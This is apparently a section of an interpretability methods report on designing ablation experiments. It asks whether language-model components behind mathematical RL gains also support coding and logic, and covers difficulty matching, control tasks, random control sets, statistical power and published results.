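Difficulty is also only a stand-in for discriminating power, a task's ability to register a given amount of damage. Some researchers therefore measure that power directly. *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction* reports that people with schizophrenia had specific deficits on the AX-CPT, a test of cognitive control, but did relatively well on another such test, the Stroop. The researchers estimated each test's *true score variance*, the variation in scores that is not measurement error. For the errors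 that mattered most, it was 2.74 on the AX-CPT and 15.76 on the Stroop. The deficit appeared on the test with less discriminating power, which was less likely to produce one artificially, so measurement alone probably did not create it.

The same reasoning can make some ablation results usable even when the tasks are not matched in difficulty. Suppose coding accuracy falls from 90% to 60% while accuracy on the control task falls from 50% to 45%. Coding loses 1.8 units of log-odds and a third of its correct answers, while the control task loses 0.2 units and a tenth of its correct answers. Coding loses more by both measures, so the difference in difficulty is not a good explanation for its larger loss.

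Another way around the problem comes from vision research, where *Windows to the soul* recommends the *psychometric function*, a curve relating performance to a property of the stimulus, such as its contrast. For logic puzzles, the property could be the number of characters. If the ablated model still solves the smallest puzzles but starts failing at a smaller size than the intact model does, the ablation probably harmed something that larger puzzles need more of. If it fails even on trivial puzzles, the damage is more likely to be general. This method works well for puzzles but much less well for programming, where no single number measures a problem's size.

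None of these objections is a reason to skip matching. They are reasons to check the matched tasks in other ways too.

### What to match, and in what order

Each requirement leaves fewer suitable problems, so the experimenter should begin with the property that can distort the comparison most.

The first quantity to match is **the intact RL model's pass rate on each problem**. Measuring it takes many samples, but substitutes that need less compute don't work well. In CircuitLens, Chen and colleagues found that the length of a mathematics problem explained only 4.4% of the variation in difficulty, and the activity of their 46 heads explained 1.6%.

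A low pass rate does not always mean that a problem is hard. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026; RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as mathematical RL) lists several problems it classed as hard because none of the model's eight attempts was marked correct. In one, the model had to work out what a man spent on pills over 14 days. Its answer, 574 dollars, is correct, but the answer key has 41 dollars, the cost for one day. In another, the key has 18 and the model wrote 18.00. Ablation cannot lower a pass rate of zero, and pass rates on problems like these don't measure reasoning.

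Tasks should also match in **chance level and answer format**, because correct guesses hide part of a loss in ability. A model that can solve half of a set of yes/no questions and guesses on the rest scores 75%. If its log-odds of solving a question fall by one, it solves 27% and scores 63%, a drop of 12 points. On a task where guessing can't succeed, the same loss would lower a 75% score to 52%. The tasks should therefore all call for free answers, with the same kind of wrapper and a lenient grader. An inaccurate grader also shrinks drops. If it misjudges one answer in five, a fall from 50% to 27% looks like a fall from 50% to 36%.

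**Solution length** matters because an ablated model has more opportunities to go wrong in a long solution. The experimenter should measure it on the intact model's answers. Prompts should also be similar in length. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between prompt length and the raw activity of the heads they studied, which almost disappeared once they adjusted for length. Without this adjustment, heads can seem more involved in coding than in logic just because the coding prompts are longer.

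**The gain from mathematical RL** comes last because experimenters have the least control over it. If RL added 12 points to coding and 2 to logic, ablating the components behind the gain can remove 12 points of gain from coding but only 2 from logic. Ideally, the coding and logic tasks have similar gains. If they don't, the experimenter can compare the share of each gain that the ablation removes, although a share of 2 points is almost impossible to measure.

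If RL did not improve the control task, undoing the effects of RL will not harm performance on it, whatever those effects were. A control task that RL did improve would be more informative, and some tasks without mathematics do improve. For example, the model that Huan and colleagues trained gained 18 points on conversational question answering. The experimenter could include one control task that RL improved and one that it did not.

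### The matching procedure

1. **Fix the conditions.** Choose the prompt, sampling settings, token limit and lenient grader for each task, and do not change them afterwards.
2. **Sample each problem many times.** With 64 answers from the intact RL model, the standard error for a problem with a 50% pass rate is about 6 points. With 8 answers, it is about 18.
3. **Sort the problems into bins by pass rate.** Four bins between 20% and 80% are enough. Leave out the rest, which are too easy, too hard or possibly mislabelled.
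4. **Draw the same number of problems per bin for every task.** Within each bin, prefer problems with solutions of similar length.
5. **Measure the baseline again.** Have the RL model and the base model answer the selected problems afresh, and use only these new answers as the baseline.

Sampling answers to 400 candidate problems for each of four tasks takes a lot of computation, but not an unusual amount. It requires about 102,000 answers, while Chen and colleagues generated about 66,000, four per problem, to estimate the difficulty of their training problems. Four answers per problem are too few for matching tasks by difficulty, because a problem with a true pass rate of 50% will come out as 0% or 100% one time in eight.

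### Why the baseline needs fresh samples

A problem can land in the 50% bin because the model solves it half the time, or because its true pass rate is higher or lower and the sample happened to give 50%. The same luck is unlikely to recur when the experimenter samples again, so the pass rate tends to move towards the average for that kind of problem, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

It can ruin a match between two tasks. Suppose the coding problems in the pool have an average pass rate of 80% and the recall questions 20%, both with a wide spread. If the pass rates follow a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$, the expected true pass rate of a problem that the model solved $k$ times out of $n$ is:

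$$\frac{a + k}{a + b + n}$$

With $a=4$ and $b=1$ for coding, a problem solved in 4 of 8 samples has an expected pass rate of 61.5%. With $a=1$ and $b=4$ for recall, the same result gives 38.5%. The two sets therefore differ by 23 points in expected pass rate, although both were matched at an observed 50%. If the experimenter used that 50% as the baseline, an ablation with no effect would seem to lower recall by 11.5 points and raise coding by the same amount. With 64 samples and the same observed rate, the expected pass rates are 52.2% and 47.8%, so the gap shrinks to 4.4 points.

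The sample-difficulty study appears to contain a real example of regression to the mean. It trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on single problems, including ten "easy" ones that the model had solved in all 8 attempts. When training began, average reward on these problems ranged from only 70% to 88%. The ten "medium" problems, which the model had solved 1 to 7 times, started at 59% to 81%. The two groups averaged about 81% and 73%, much closer than their labels suggest. One "hard" problem, which the model had failed in all 8 attempts, started at 43%. Regression to the mean is the likeliest explanation, although different prompts or sampling settings at the two stages could have contributed.

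If the fresh baselines differ by more than a few points, it's better to shift the bins for one task, draw new problems and measure again. Just dropping the problems that spoil the match would select on luck again. Estimating each pass rate with the formula above before sorting would avoid most of this trouble.

Picking problems that the RL model solved often and the base model rarely solved will exaggerate the gain from mathematical RL. Part of the measured gain will then disappear on fresh samples, even without ablation.

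### Coding tasks

In *program-output prediction*, the model reads a short program and predicts its printed output or return value. Each problem has a single short answer, and the experimenter can make problems harder by adding lines or loops. CRUXEval, a public benchmark of this kind, has 800 short Python functions.

Output prediction can end up testing mathematics instead of programming. If the program multiplies two numbers, the model needs multiplication, so a drop after ablating arithmetic components is not evidence that they support programming. The programs should therefore mostly manipulate text and lists. For example, one might reverse a word, remove its vowels and return the third letter.

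*Program writing* is the ability people want to explain, and mathematical RL has produced measured gains in it. But solutions vary in length, the grader has to run them, and formatting errors can account for much of the score. HumanEval and MBPP are also poor choices for matching. Both have been public since 2021, so current models may well have seen their solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model that Yin and colleagues trained solved 83% of HumanEval, so few of its 164 problems are likely to fall in the middle bins.

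LiveCodeBench is more suitable because it records when each problem was published, so an experimenter can restrict the test to problems that appeared after the model's training data was collected. This is harder with recent models because fewer problems have been published since their data was collected, and developers do not always disclose when that data ends. Another way to check for memorized problems is to give the model the first half of a problem statement and see whether it continues with the original text.

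It makes sense to use both kinds of task, because output prediction allows close matching and precise measurement, and program writing shows whether the result extends to the task of interest. If ablation harms output prediction but not program writing, the components probably help the model trace a calculation, and the gain in writing programs needs another explanation.

### Logic tasks

Generated puzzles are the easiest tasks to match for difficulty. A program can produce as many as the experimenter needs, check the answers exactly, and adjust the puzzles' size until the model solves about half of them.

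Knights-and-knaves puzzles are the best first choice for the logic task. Two separate experiments found that mathematical RL improved scores on them by about nine points. A puzzle with $n$ characters has $2^n$ possible answers, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time with two characters but about 3% with five. Two-character puzzles are therefore a poor match for coding problems, which random guessing almost never solves.

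ZebraLogic puzzles ask the solver to work out, for example, who lives in which house and what each person drinks. With $N$ houses and $M$ attributes, there are $(N!)^M$ possible grids, which is 216 for three houses and three attributes and about 25 billion for five of each. Guessing is rarely a concern, but the model has to report a whole grid in the required layout. The near-zero starting score in the experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that scores from a strict grader can reflect formatting rather than logic. Asking for a single cell would make the answer simpler but easier to guess.

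Reasoning Gym is a library of more than a hundred puzzle generators, including versions of both these puzzles. It is most useful for testing whether a result depends on one type of puzzle.

A newly generated puzzle cannot have been in the training data, but many others like it may have been. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained directly on these puzzles can learn to solve almost all of them, so the experimenter should check that neither checkpoint had such training and then reword the puzzles. Knights and knaves could become two kinds of robot, one that reports what its sensor detects and one that reports the opposite. If accuracy drops sharply, the model was relying on the familiar wording.

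### Two control tasks

No single control task can rule out all the alternatives, so the best design has at least two, with different weaknesses.

In a **hard factual recall** task, the model answers open-ended questions, such as the birth year of a minor nineteenth-century painter. The experimenter selects facts obscure enough that pass rates before ablation match those on the coding problems. If ablation lowers accuracy on coding but not on recall, general damage that impairs every difficult task does not explain the drop. If both tasks require the same answer format, a failure to produce that format does not explain it either.

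Recall has several limits as a control task. Its answers are short, so it cannot test whether the ablation harms all long outputs. A model often either knows a fact or doesn't, which leaves few questions in the middle bins. Reasoning models may also reason their way to a date from other facts, such as when the painter's teacher died. Telling the model to answer immediately prevents this but makes the answers even shorter. Finally, recall may depend on different layers or types of components from those in the math gain set, in which case it could survive an ablation that would disrupt almost any other task.

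A control task could require long output but little reasoning, such as turning a table of 200 people and cities into 200 sentences in the same order. If the model makes an error in 0.35% of rows, it gets the entire table right about half the time, and the experimenter can adjust the number of rows to match the coding pass rate. Requiring every row to be correct makes the control very sensitive. If ablation doubles the error rate per row, the pass rate falls from about 50% to 25%. If the pass rate stays the same under an ablation that harms coding, the damage is unlikely to come from a general inability to write at length.

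The table task is also an imperfect control. Copying a name from the right row uses attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, and a model needs such heads to track variables in a program. Ablating them would harm both the control task and coding, so the experimenter might wrongly dismiss a mechanism that mathematics and coding share. It would help to record whether the model copies the wrong entry, skips a row or stops early.

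The table also fixes the length of the output, so components that make the model continue thinking or recheck its work have little effect on this task. Performance on the control can therefore survive ablation even if the math gain set supports coding only by making the model deliberate for longer. To test that explanation, the experimenter still has to compare the length of coding solutions before and after ablation.

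| Task | Chance of a correct guess | How to adjust difficulty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program-output prediction | close to zero for text outputs | add lines or loops | can become an arithmetic test |
| Program writing | zero | select by pass rate | variable length, possible contamination |
| Knights and knaves | $1/2^n$ | add characters | familiar wording |
| Zebra puzzles | $1/(N!)^M$ | add houses or attributes | demanding answer layout |
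| Factual recall | close to zero | choose more obscure facts | short answers |
| Table to sentences | zero | add rows | depends on copying |

### Difficulty also affects which components the search finds

If the mathematics problems used to find the math gain set are much harder than the coding problems, the search may favour components that are used only on harder problems. Coding would then seem independent of the mathematical gain.

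*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* provides indirect evidence for this concern. The researchers sampled eight answers to each problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and divided the problems into easy (all eight correct), hard (none correct) and medium (the rest). They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each group. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.9% to 38.1% after training on medium problems, to 33.6% after easy ones and to 31.9% after hard ones.

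They then used a single fixed dictionary to follow 24,576 learned features in one layer through each training run. They scored each feature by how much more active it was on words associated with reasoning than on other words. Many features grew stronger at every difficulty level, and these mostly responded to basic elements of a written solution, such as defining a variable or introducing a conclusion.

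Other features rose strongly in one run but much less or not at all in the other two. Of these, 5 were specific to easy problems, 4 to medium problems and 35 to hard problems. Some of the hard-problem features promote words such as "implies", "assume" and "constructions", which suggest proof-style reasoning. The researchers think most of the rest are probably statistical artefacts.

The 35 features are weaker evidence than they seem. A feature that rose under both easy and medium training counts as specific to neither, so if those two runs were similar, hard training would have the most features specific to it because it differed from the other two. The study also selected features for their association with certain words and did not ablate them. In another analysis, the features that grew most under training on single hard problems responded to "therefore", "so" and "is", which are common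 in long explanations whether or not the reasoning is sound.

The study also varied the difficulty of the *training* problems, whereas an experimenter searching for the math gain set chooses the difficulty of the *test* problems. It therefore shows most directly that two models with mathematical RL may have different math gain sets because one trained on harder problems. But a search that uses only problems of certain difficulties will probably favour any features that matter only at those difficulties. The CircuitLens search deliberately favoured such features by contrasting olympiad-style problems with single-step arithmetic.

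The mathematics problems used to search for components should come from the same pass-rate bins as the coding, logic and control problems. The experimenter can also run the search separately on the easier and harder halves of the mathematics problems. Components found in both searches are the safest choices for ablation. If the two searches find mostly different components, the experimenter should ablate each set separately and test the effect on coding and logic problems of the corresponding difficulty.

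## Which comparisons separate shared reasoning from general damage?

Suppose ablating the math gain set lowers a model's coding score from 60% to 45%. Shared reasoning would explain the drop, but there are at least four other explanations, each of which needs its own comparison. Removing any set of that size might do the same damage. The components might have supported coding equally well before mathematical RL. The set might mix components that serve mathematics with others that serve only coding. Or coding might suffer whenever the model loses anything important.

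### Random control sets

To find out what any lesion of that size does, the experimenter ablates randomly chosen components from outside the math gain set. Li and Subramani matched their control sets to each circuit in number and type, so a circuit of 20 heads and 3 MLP blocks got a control of 20 other heads and 3 other blocks. If $A$ is the intact model's accuracy, and $A^{-S}$ and $A^{-C}$ are its accuracies without the selected set and without the control set, Li and Subramani define the selected set's *necessity* as:

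$$\text{necessity} = \frac{A^{-C} - A^{-S}}{A}$$

With accuracies of 60% for the intact model, 57% without the control set and 45% without the selected set, necessity is 0.20.

The control set should also match the selected set in layer depth, because some layers contain heads that the whole network relies on. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated three random early-layer heads, one at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Ablating two of them changed GSM8K accuracy by less than 2 points each, but ablating the third lowered it by 45.4 points. One remedy is to match the sets layer by layer, as *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* does for its reasoning heads.

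Mishra's three results average 14.9 points, but that average is not representative of any of them. Mishra therefore asks for 10 to 20 random heads from each band of layers and a check that the answers still have a readable format. Most studies use fewer draws. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports five random draws for each number of heads, and the study of deductive reasoning used three.

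If the math gain set were no different from $R$ random sets, it would do the most damage with probability $1/(R+1)$. CircuitLens used six random sets, which makes that probability 1 in 7, so even ranking first would be weak evidence that the math gain set differs from them. Reducing the probability to 5% requires 19 random sets.

Beating random sets is still an easy test to pass, because most random components do little and almost any search will find components that do more. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), zeroing the heads selected by the search cut accuracy from 65.63% to zero, while zeroing a random set cut it to 37.50%. The researchers also ranked heads by how strongly the model reacted to injected random activity. Zeroing the heads chosen this way cut accuracy to 12.50%, even though the signal used to find them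 had no meaning. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 32 problems, in which case the gap between 12.50% and zero is four problems.

A stricter control would also match the math gain set in general importance. The experimenter could draw many random sets and keep those whose ablation raises the model's loss on ordinary prose, such as news articles, about as much as ablating the math gain set does. If ablating the math gain set still harms coding more than ablating these matched sets, general importance is a poor explanation for the difference.

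Sometimes ablating random sets of components does so much damage that comparing them with the selected set is useless. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the Qwen3 models' accuracy fell much further without the selected heads than without random ones, but Mistral's accuracy dropped sharply either way. In a case like Mistral's, the experimenter would need to ablate fewer components.

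### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. All four tasks start at 60%, and the scores are percentages of problems solved.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Logic | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact RL model | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Random control set ablated | 58 | 57 | 58 | 58 |
| Math gain set ablated | 40 | 45 | 55 | 57 |
| Net drop | 18 | 12 | 3 | 1 |

The *net drop* is the score after ablating the random control set minus the score after ablating the math gain set. Ablating the math gain set lowers the coding score by 15 points, and ablating the random control set lowers it by 3, so the net drop is 12.

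Factual recall should not need mathematical reasoning, so its net drop of 1 point is an estimate of the general damage that remains. Subtracting it from the other net drops gives a *transfer ratio*. If $D$ is a net drop, then:

$$T_{\text{task}} = \frac{D_{\text{task}} - D_{\text{recall}}}{D_{\text{math}} - D_{\text{recall}}}$$

The ratio is 0.65 (11/17) for coding and 0.12 (2/17) for logic. In this example, the math gain set matters about two thirds as much for coding as for mathematics, and very little for logic.

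A ratio of 0.65 could arise because every component in the set matters somewhat less for coding, or because two thirds of them matter equally for both subjects, so it doesn't establish that the subjects share 65% of their components. The table also omits the base model, so we can't read the ratio as the share of the coding gain that came from these components.

The ratio is also imprecise. If each net drop has a standard error of 1.5 points, the ratio's 95% interval is roughly 0.43 to 0.86 for coding and −0.11 to 0.35 for logic. So logic might depend on the set a third as much as mathematics does, or not at all. If the net drop in mathematics were only 3 or 4 points, the denominator would be close to zero and the ratio would be too unstable to interpret.

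Subtracting the recall drop assumes that general damage lowers every task's score by the same number of points, which is more plausible when all the tasks start at the same level. We can check whether the choice of scale matters by repeating the calculation in log-odds. The net losses are then 0.73 for mathematics, 0.48 for coding, 0.12 for logic and 0.04 for recall. After subtracting the recall loss from each, the ratio to mathematics is 0.64 for coding and 0.12 for logic. The scale makes almost no difference here because the tasks started at the same level.

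### The same ablation in the base model

The base model may already have used the math gain set to write programs, and mathematical RL may only have taught it to use those components for mathematics too. In that case, the components would not explain why coding improved.

To test this, the experimenter ablates the same math gain set and random control set in the base model and measures coding. The next table repeats the RL model's coding scores from the worked example and adds scores for three possible base models. All the scores are invented.

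| Coding | Intact | Random set ablated | Math gain set ablated | Net drop | Net loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL model | 60 | 57 | 45 | 12 | 0.48 |
| Base model A | 50 | 47 | 44 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Base model B | 50 | 47 | 35 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Base model C | 20 | 17 | 11 | 6 | 0.51 |

With base model A, the RL model leads by 10 points when the random set is removed and by 1 point when the math gain set is removed. Nine of the ten points therefore depend on the math gain set, as shared reasoning predicts.

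This reading is wrong for base model B. The RL model's scores and its transfer ratio of 0.65 are the same, but it leads the base model by 10 points under both ablations, so the coding gain must have come from something else.

Base model C is harder to interpret because the RL model loses twice as many points as the base model but slightly less in log-odds. A weak base model distorts this comparison just as it distorts the gain score, so the experimenter should credit the gain to these components only if the RL model loses more on both scales.

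### Components found for coding

Suppose the math gain set has 40 heads. Thirty serve only mathematics, and the other 10 serve only coding but were included because the search was noisy. Ablating all 40 harms both subjects, although no head supports both.

The *reverse ablation* can expose such a mixture. The experimenter searches for the components behind the coding gain, using coding problems that appear nowhere else in the test, then measures how ablating them affects mathematics performance. In the example, this search would find the 10 coding heads and others like them, and removing them would not change mathematics performance. If the two subjects share components, the search should also find the shared ones, and removing them should lower mathematics performance.

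The experimenter can also check which components the two searches share. Two random sets of 40 heads from a model with 784 would share about two. If the sets share 15, the experimenter can ablate those 15 alone, then the 25 found only for mathematics, then the 25 found only for coding, each with its own random controls. If the two subjects rely on shared reasoning, ablating the 15 should cause much of the damage in both.

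Without the control task, this result would not be enough to distinguish shared reasoning from general damage. When Li and Subramani divided their circuits in this way, removing the components that two tasks shared did the most damage on every task except addition. But those components were mostly MLP blocks that nearly every task needed.

### Components found for factual recall

Coding might fail whenever the model loses components that matter for any task. Ablating random sets of components cannot rule this out, because those sets contain few important components. A better comparison is to ablate a set found by the same method as the math components, but on a task that needs little reasoning.

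Park and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their distilled models, using heads from the circuit for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered scores on four benchmarks by between 1.5 and 10 points, while zeroing the trivia heads reduced all four scores to zero. The trivia heads were evidently needed for much more than trivia, and the drops from zeroing the reasoning heads look unremarkable by comparison. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the trivia heads did little harm, and the score on AIME 2024 even rose from 40.0% to 50.0%. The same comparison can therefore give different results in two models of the same family.

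For a fair comparison, ablating the recall set should damage recall about as much as ablating the math gain set damages mathematics, which is a net drop of about 18 points in the worked example. If ablating the recall set also lowers coding by 12 points, the original 12-point drop is not evidence of anything specific to mathematics. If coding falls by only 1 or 2 points, fragility is a poor explanation for the original drop. The specificity gap summarizes such comparisons across several tasks.

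Mathematical RL may not have improved recall. If it didn't, the experimenter can't search for heads behind a recall gain and has to select heads that matter for recall in general, which are more likely to matter for everything. In that case, it is worth also selecting heads that matter for mathematics in general, so that at least one comparison is between sets chosen by the same rule.

### How many problems does the test need?

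AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% that Park and colleagues report after an ablation is a difference of one problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on this benchmark varied by up to 15 points when only the random seed for sampling answers changed.

The intact and ablated models should answer the same problems, so that the experimenter can compare them problem by problem. Only the problems on which the outcomes differ carry information about the drop. Let $d$ be the share of such problems and $\delta$ the drop in accuracy. If the intact model alone solves 10% of the problems and the ablated model alone solves 5%, then $d$ is 0.15 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The number of problems needed is:

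$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2 \times (0.15 - 0.0025)}{0.0025} \approx 460$$

The two $z$ values set a 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. The formula assumes one answer per problem from each model, problems drawn independently from a larger pool, and enough problems for a normal approximation. Kotawala (2026) gives an equivalent formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* and warns against a common mistake in adjusting for pairing. Many calculators are designed for two separate groups, and adjusting their output in the obvious way gives about half the correct number of problems. In Kotawala's example, this adjustment gives 515 problems instead of 1,028.

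Showing that coding scores fall more than recall scores takes more problems than showing that coding scores fall at all. The two tasks use different problems, so the experimenter can't pair problems across them, and the variances of the two drops add. Detecting a 5-point difference between the drops takes about 925 problems per task.

These figures are for planning and are not significance thresholds. With 460 problems, an observed drop of about 3.5 points would already be significant. With 200 problems, the smallest drop a study would detect 80% of the time is about 7.7 points, so "no significant difference" would rule out very little. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about tests of that size in long-video QA.

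The required number of problems depends heavily on $d$, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) also shows. When Chen and colleagues compared two RL models in CircuitLens, with each model always choosing its most likely next token, outcomes differed on 7% to 8% of problems. Sampled answers differ much more often. If pass rates are spread evenly between 20% and 80%, as in the matched tasks, two samples from the same model differ in outcome on 44% of problems. Detecting a 5-point drop with one sample per problem would then take about 1,370 problems.

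### Several answers to each problem

Sampling each problem several times reduces this noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for $K$ answers per problem from each model:

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\left(\omega^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's answers to a single problem vary, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true drop varies from problem to problem. For the matched tasks, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are each about 0.22. If the true drops have a standard deviation of 10 points, $\omega^2$ is 0.01.

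| Answers per problem | Problems needed for a 5-point drop | Total answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,410 | about 1,410 |
| 8 | about 200 | about 1,600 |
| 64 | about 50 | about 3,400 |

Sampling eight answers per problem takes slightly more computation in total but needs only a seventh of the problems, which is worthwhile because well-matched coding problems are scarce. Increasing to 64 is less worthwhile because extra samples don't reduce $\omega^2$. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that sampling noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, pairing the problems and averaging over many answers reduced the smallest significant difference from about 11 points to between 2 and 4.

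If a model answers each problem eight times, the standard error should be calculated from the average score on each problem, because answers to the same problem are not independent. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, handles this by resampling whole questions along with all their answers. Puzzles built from one template should also be treated as a group. On one reading test with groups of questions about the same passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

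Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise. At temperature zero, the model may always solve a problem that it previously solved 51% of the time, and a slight change can make it always fail that problem. This moves the noise into $\omega^2$, where more samples can't remove it.

### Several searches and several training runs

Testing on more problems makes the result more precise for one set of components in one model, but it doesn't show whether another search or training run would give the same result.

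Mishra's experiments show how much an ablation's result can depend on the way components are chosen for removal. They compared two methods of ranking attention heads, repeating each ranking with different sample solutions. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the difference in accuracy between the methods was −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8 points in three repetitions. The average was close to zero, but three results that vary this widely can't establish that the methods are equally good.

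Training runs also differ, even when they use the same recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe and different random seeds. The scores varied more between seeds than under any change of data or recipe the researchers tried. In CircuitLens, five RL runs with the same recipe scored between 83.7% and 90.0% on GSM8K.

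The experimenter should therefore train several copies of the RL model and repeat the whole test, including the search, in each one. With five copies, a test that uses only the sign of each result can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, as Chen and colleagues point out. With six, which is feasible for a small model, the minimum is about 0.03.

Du and colleagues similarly ablated their arithmetic features in models trained with four different RL algorithms. This lowered GSM8K accuracy by 34 to 37 points, while ablating the formatting features lowered it by less than one point. This is good evidence that the effect on arithmetic is not specific to one run. However, the drops are about three times the 12-point drop in their main comparison, probably because the grading was different.

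### Correcting for many tests

A thorough experiment might test two subjects, two sizes of component and three replacement values, for a total of 12 comparisons. If the math gain set had no effect on anything and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 46%.

Holm's method controls this risk. The experimenter sorts the 12 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, so it suits an exploratory search better than a final test.

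Correcting for 12 comparisons, which lowers the significance level to 0.05/12, raises the number of problems needed to detect a 5-point drop from 460 to about 810. The experimenter needs fewer problems if they name one main comparison in advance, such as the net drop on coding minus the net drop on recall under mean ablation, and treat the others as checks.

### Which conclusions do the results permit?

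In the table below, a task "falls" if its net drop is clearly above zero. It "holds" only if the results rule out any drop large enough to matter, for example 3 points. A non-significant result is not enough. If ablation changes the outcome on 15% of problems but has no net effect, it takes about 640 problems to get a 95% confidence interval of ±3 points.

Du and colleagues found essentially no change in logical deduction when they ablated the arithmetic features. Their mathematics scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems. If the logic test was the same size, the uncertainty interval would be about 7 points either way, so a modest effect on logic remains possible.

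| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Coding falls no further without the math gain set than without random sets | The size of the lesion explains the drop. |
| Coding and recall both fall by similar amounts | The set contains components that many tasks need. |
| Coding falls and recall holds, but the recall set harms coding just as much | Coding is fragile, and the drop is not evidence of a special link with mathematics. |
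| Coding falls and recall holds, but the base model loses as much on coding | Coding needs the components, but its gain does not depend on them. |
| Coding falls, recall holds and the base model loses much less, but the coding set spares mathematics | Part of the coding gain depends on the math gain set, which may be a mixture of separate components. |
| The same, except that the coding set also harms mathematics, and the recall set spares both | Mathematics and coding share components that contribute to both gains. |
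| Mathematics falls and coding holds | The coding gain does not require these components, though backups may have hidden their role. |
| The interval for coding includes both zero and a large drop | None. The test needs more problems, samples or training runs. |

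## What have ablations across domains found so far?

Each of the closest published experiments lacks at least one part of the full test. Some include coding or logic tasks but don't compare the model before and after RL. Others use a model trained with RL on mathematics but don't include coding tasks.

### Neurons that predict success in mathematics

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) came close to the full test in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They used mathematics problems to choose components in a 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL model, which had gone through mathematical RL. They then ablated those components and tested the model on factual recall as well as reasoning.

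Their "neurons" are single entries in the residual stream, not the MLP neurons of most other studies. To find them, they trained a small network, called a *value probe*, to read one layer's residual stream and predict whether the model would get the problem right. Let $V(s_t)$ be the prediction after $t$ tokens, $T$ the length of the solution, and $r$ the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training minimizes:

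$$\big(r - V(s_T)\big)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})\big)^2$$

The first term pulls the final prediction towards the outcome. The others pull each earlier prediction towards the next one, which the constant $\gamma$ can discount slightly. Xu and colleagues then ranked the entries by the size of the probe's weights on them, and called the top-ranked ones *value neurons*. Zeroing the top 1% in layer 2, about 36 of 3,584 entries, had these effects:

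| Benchmark | Intact | Value neurons zeroed | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.2% | 37.0% | 1.64 |
| GSM8K | 93.0% | 52.8% | 2.47 |
| ARC (school science questions) | 82.2% | 66.2% | 0.86 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 42.6% | 46.2% | −0.15 |
| EntityQuestions (factual recall) | 27.2% | 24.2% | 0.16 |

The recall questions were harder than the mathematics problems before the ablation, so the tasks were not matched in difficulty. But mathematics performance fell far more on both scales, and the difference in difficulty is not a good explanation for a gap that large.

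Answer length might explain why ablating the value neurons lowers accuracy more on MATH-500 than on recall questions. If MATH-500 solutions average 500 tokens, a fatal error at 0.14% of tokens would be enough to lower accuracy from 75.2% to 37.0%. At the same rate, a ten-token answer to a recall question would go wrong only about 1.4% of the time, lowering accuracy by less than a point. The results therefore don't show whether the value neurons support reasoning or just long answers. A control task with long answers and little reasoning would help distinguish the two.

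The comparisons with other sets of neurons are stronger. On MATH-500, zeroing a random 1% of entries in one of layers 2 to 5 changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Xu and colleagues also trained a probe of the same design to predict the next token instead of success, and zeroing its top 1% did not lower accuracy. The comparison set with the largest effect was chosen by Wanda, a method for deciding which parts of a network to prune. Zeroing that set in layer 3 lowered accuracy by 27.0 points, compared with 61.6 for the value neurons.

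Zeroing the value neurons damaged mathematics least in layer 2. In layer 5, it reduced accuracy to 1.2%. Xu and colleagues report recall only for layer 2, so recall might not survive the ablations that do more damage to mathematics.

The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say the value neurons may overlap with entries that have very large values. If so, mean ablation might do much less damage than zeroing. The probe may also respond partly to superficial cues. In four other models, it ranked a solved problem above an unsolved one 67% of the time on average, while ranking by question length alone did so 62% of the time.

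Xu and colleagues chose the value neurons because they predicted success after RL, without testing for a contribution to the improvement, so the set does not isolate the neurons behind the math gains. They compared this model with another RL model trained from the same base and found that the two shared more value neurons than expected by chance. This overlap would be expected if the base model already had the shared neurons, but similar training could also have produced them in both models.

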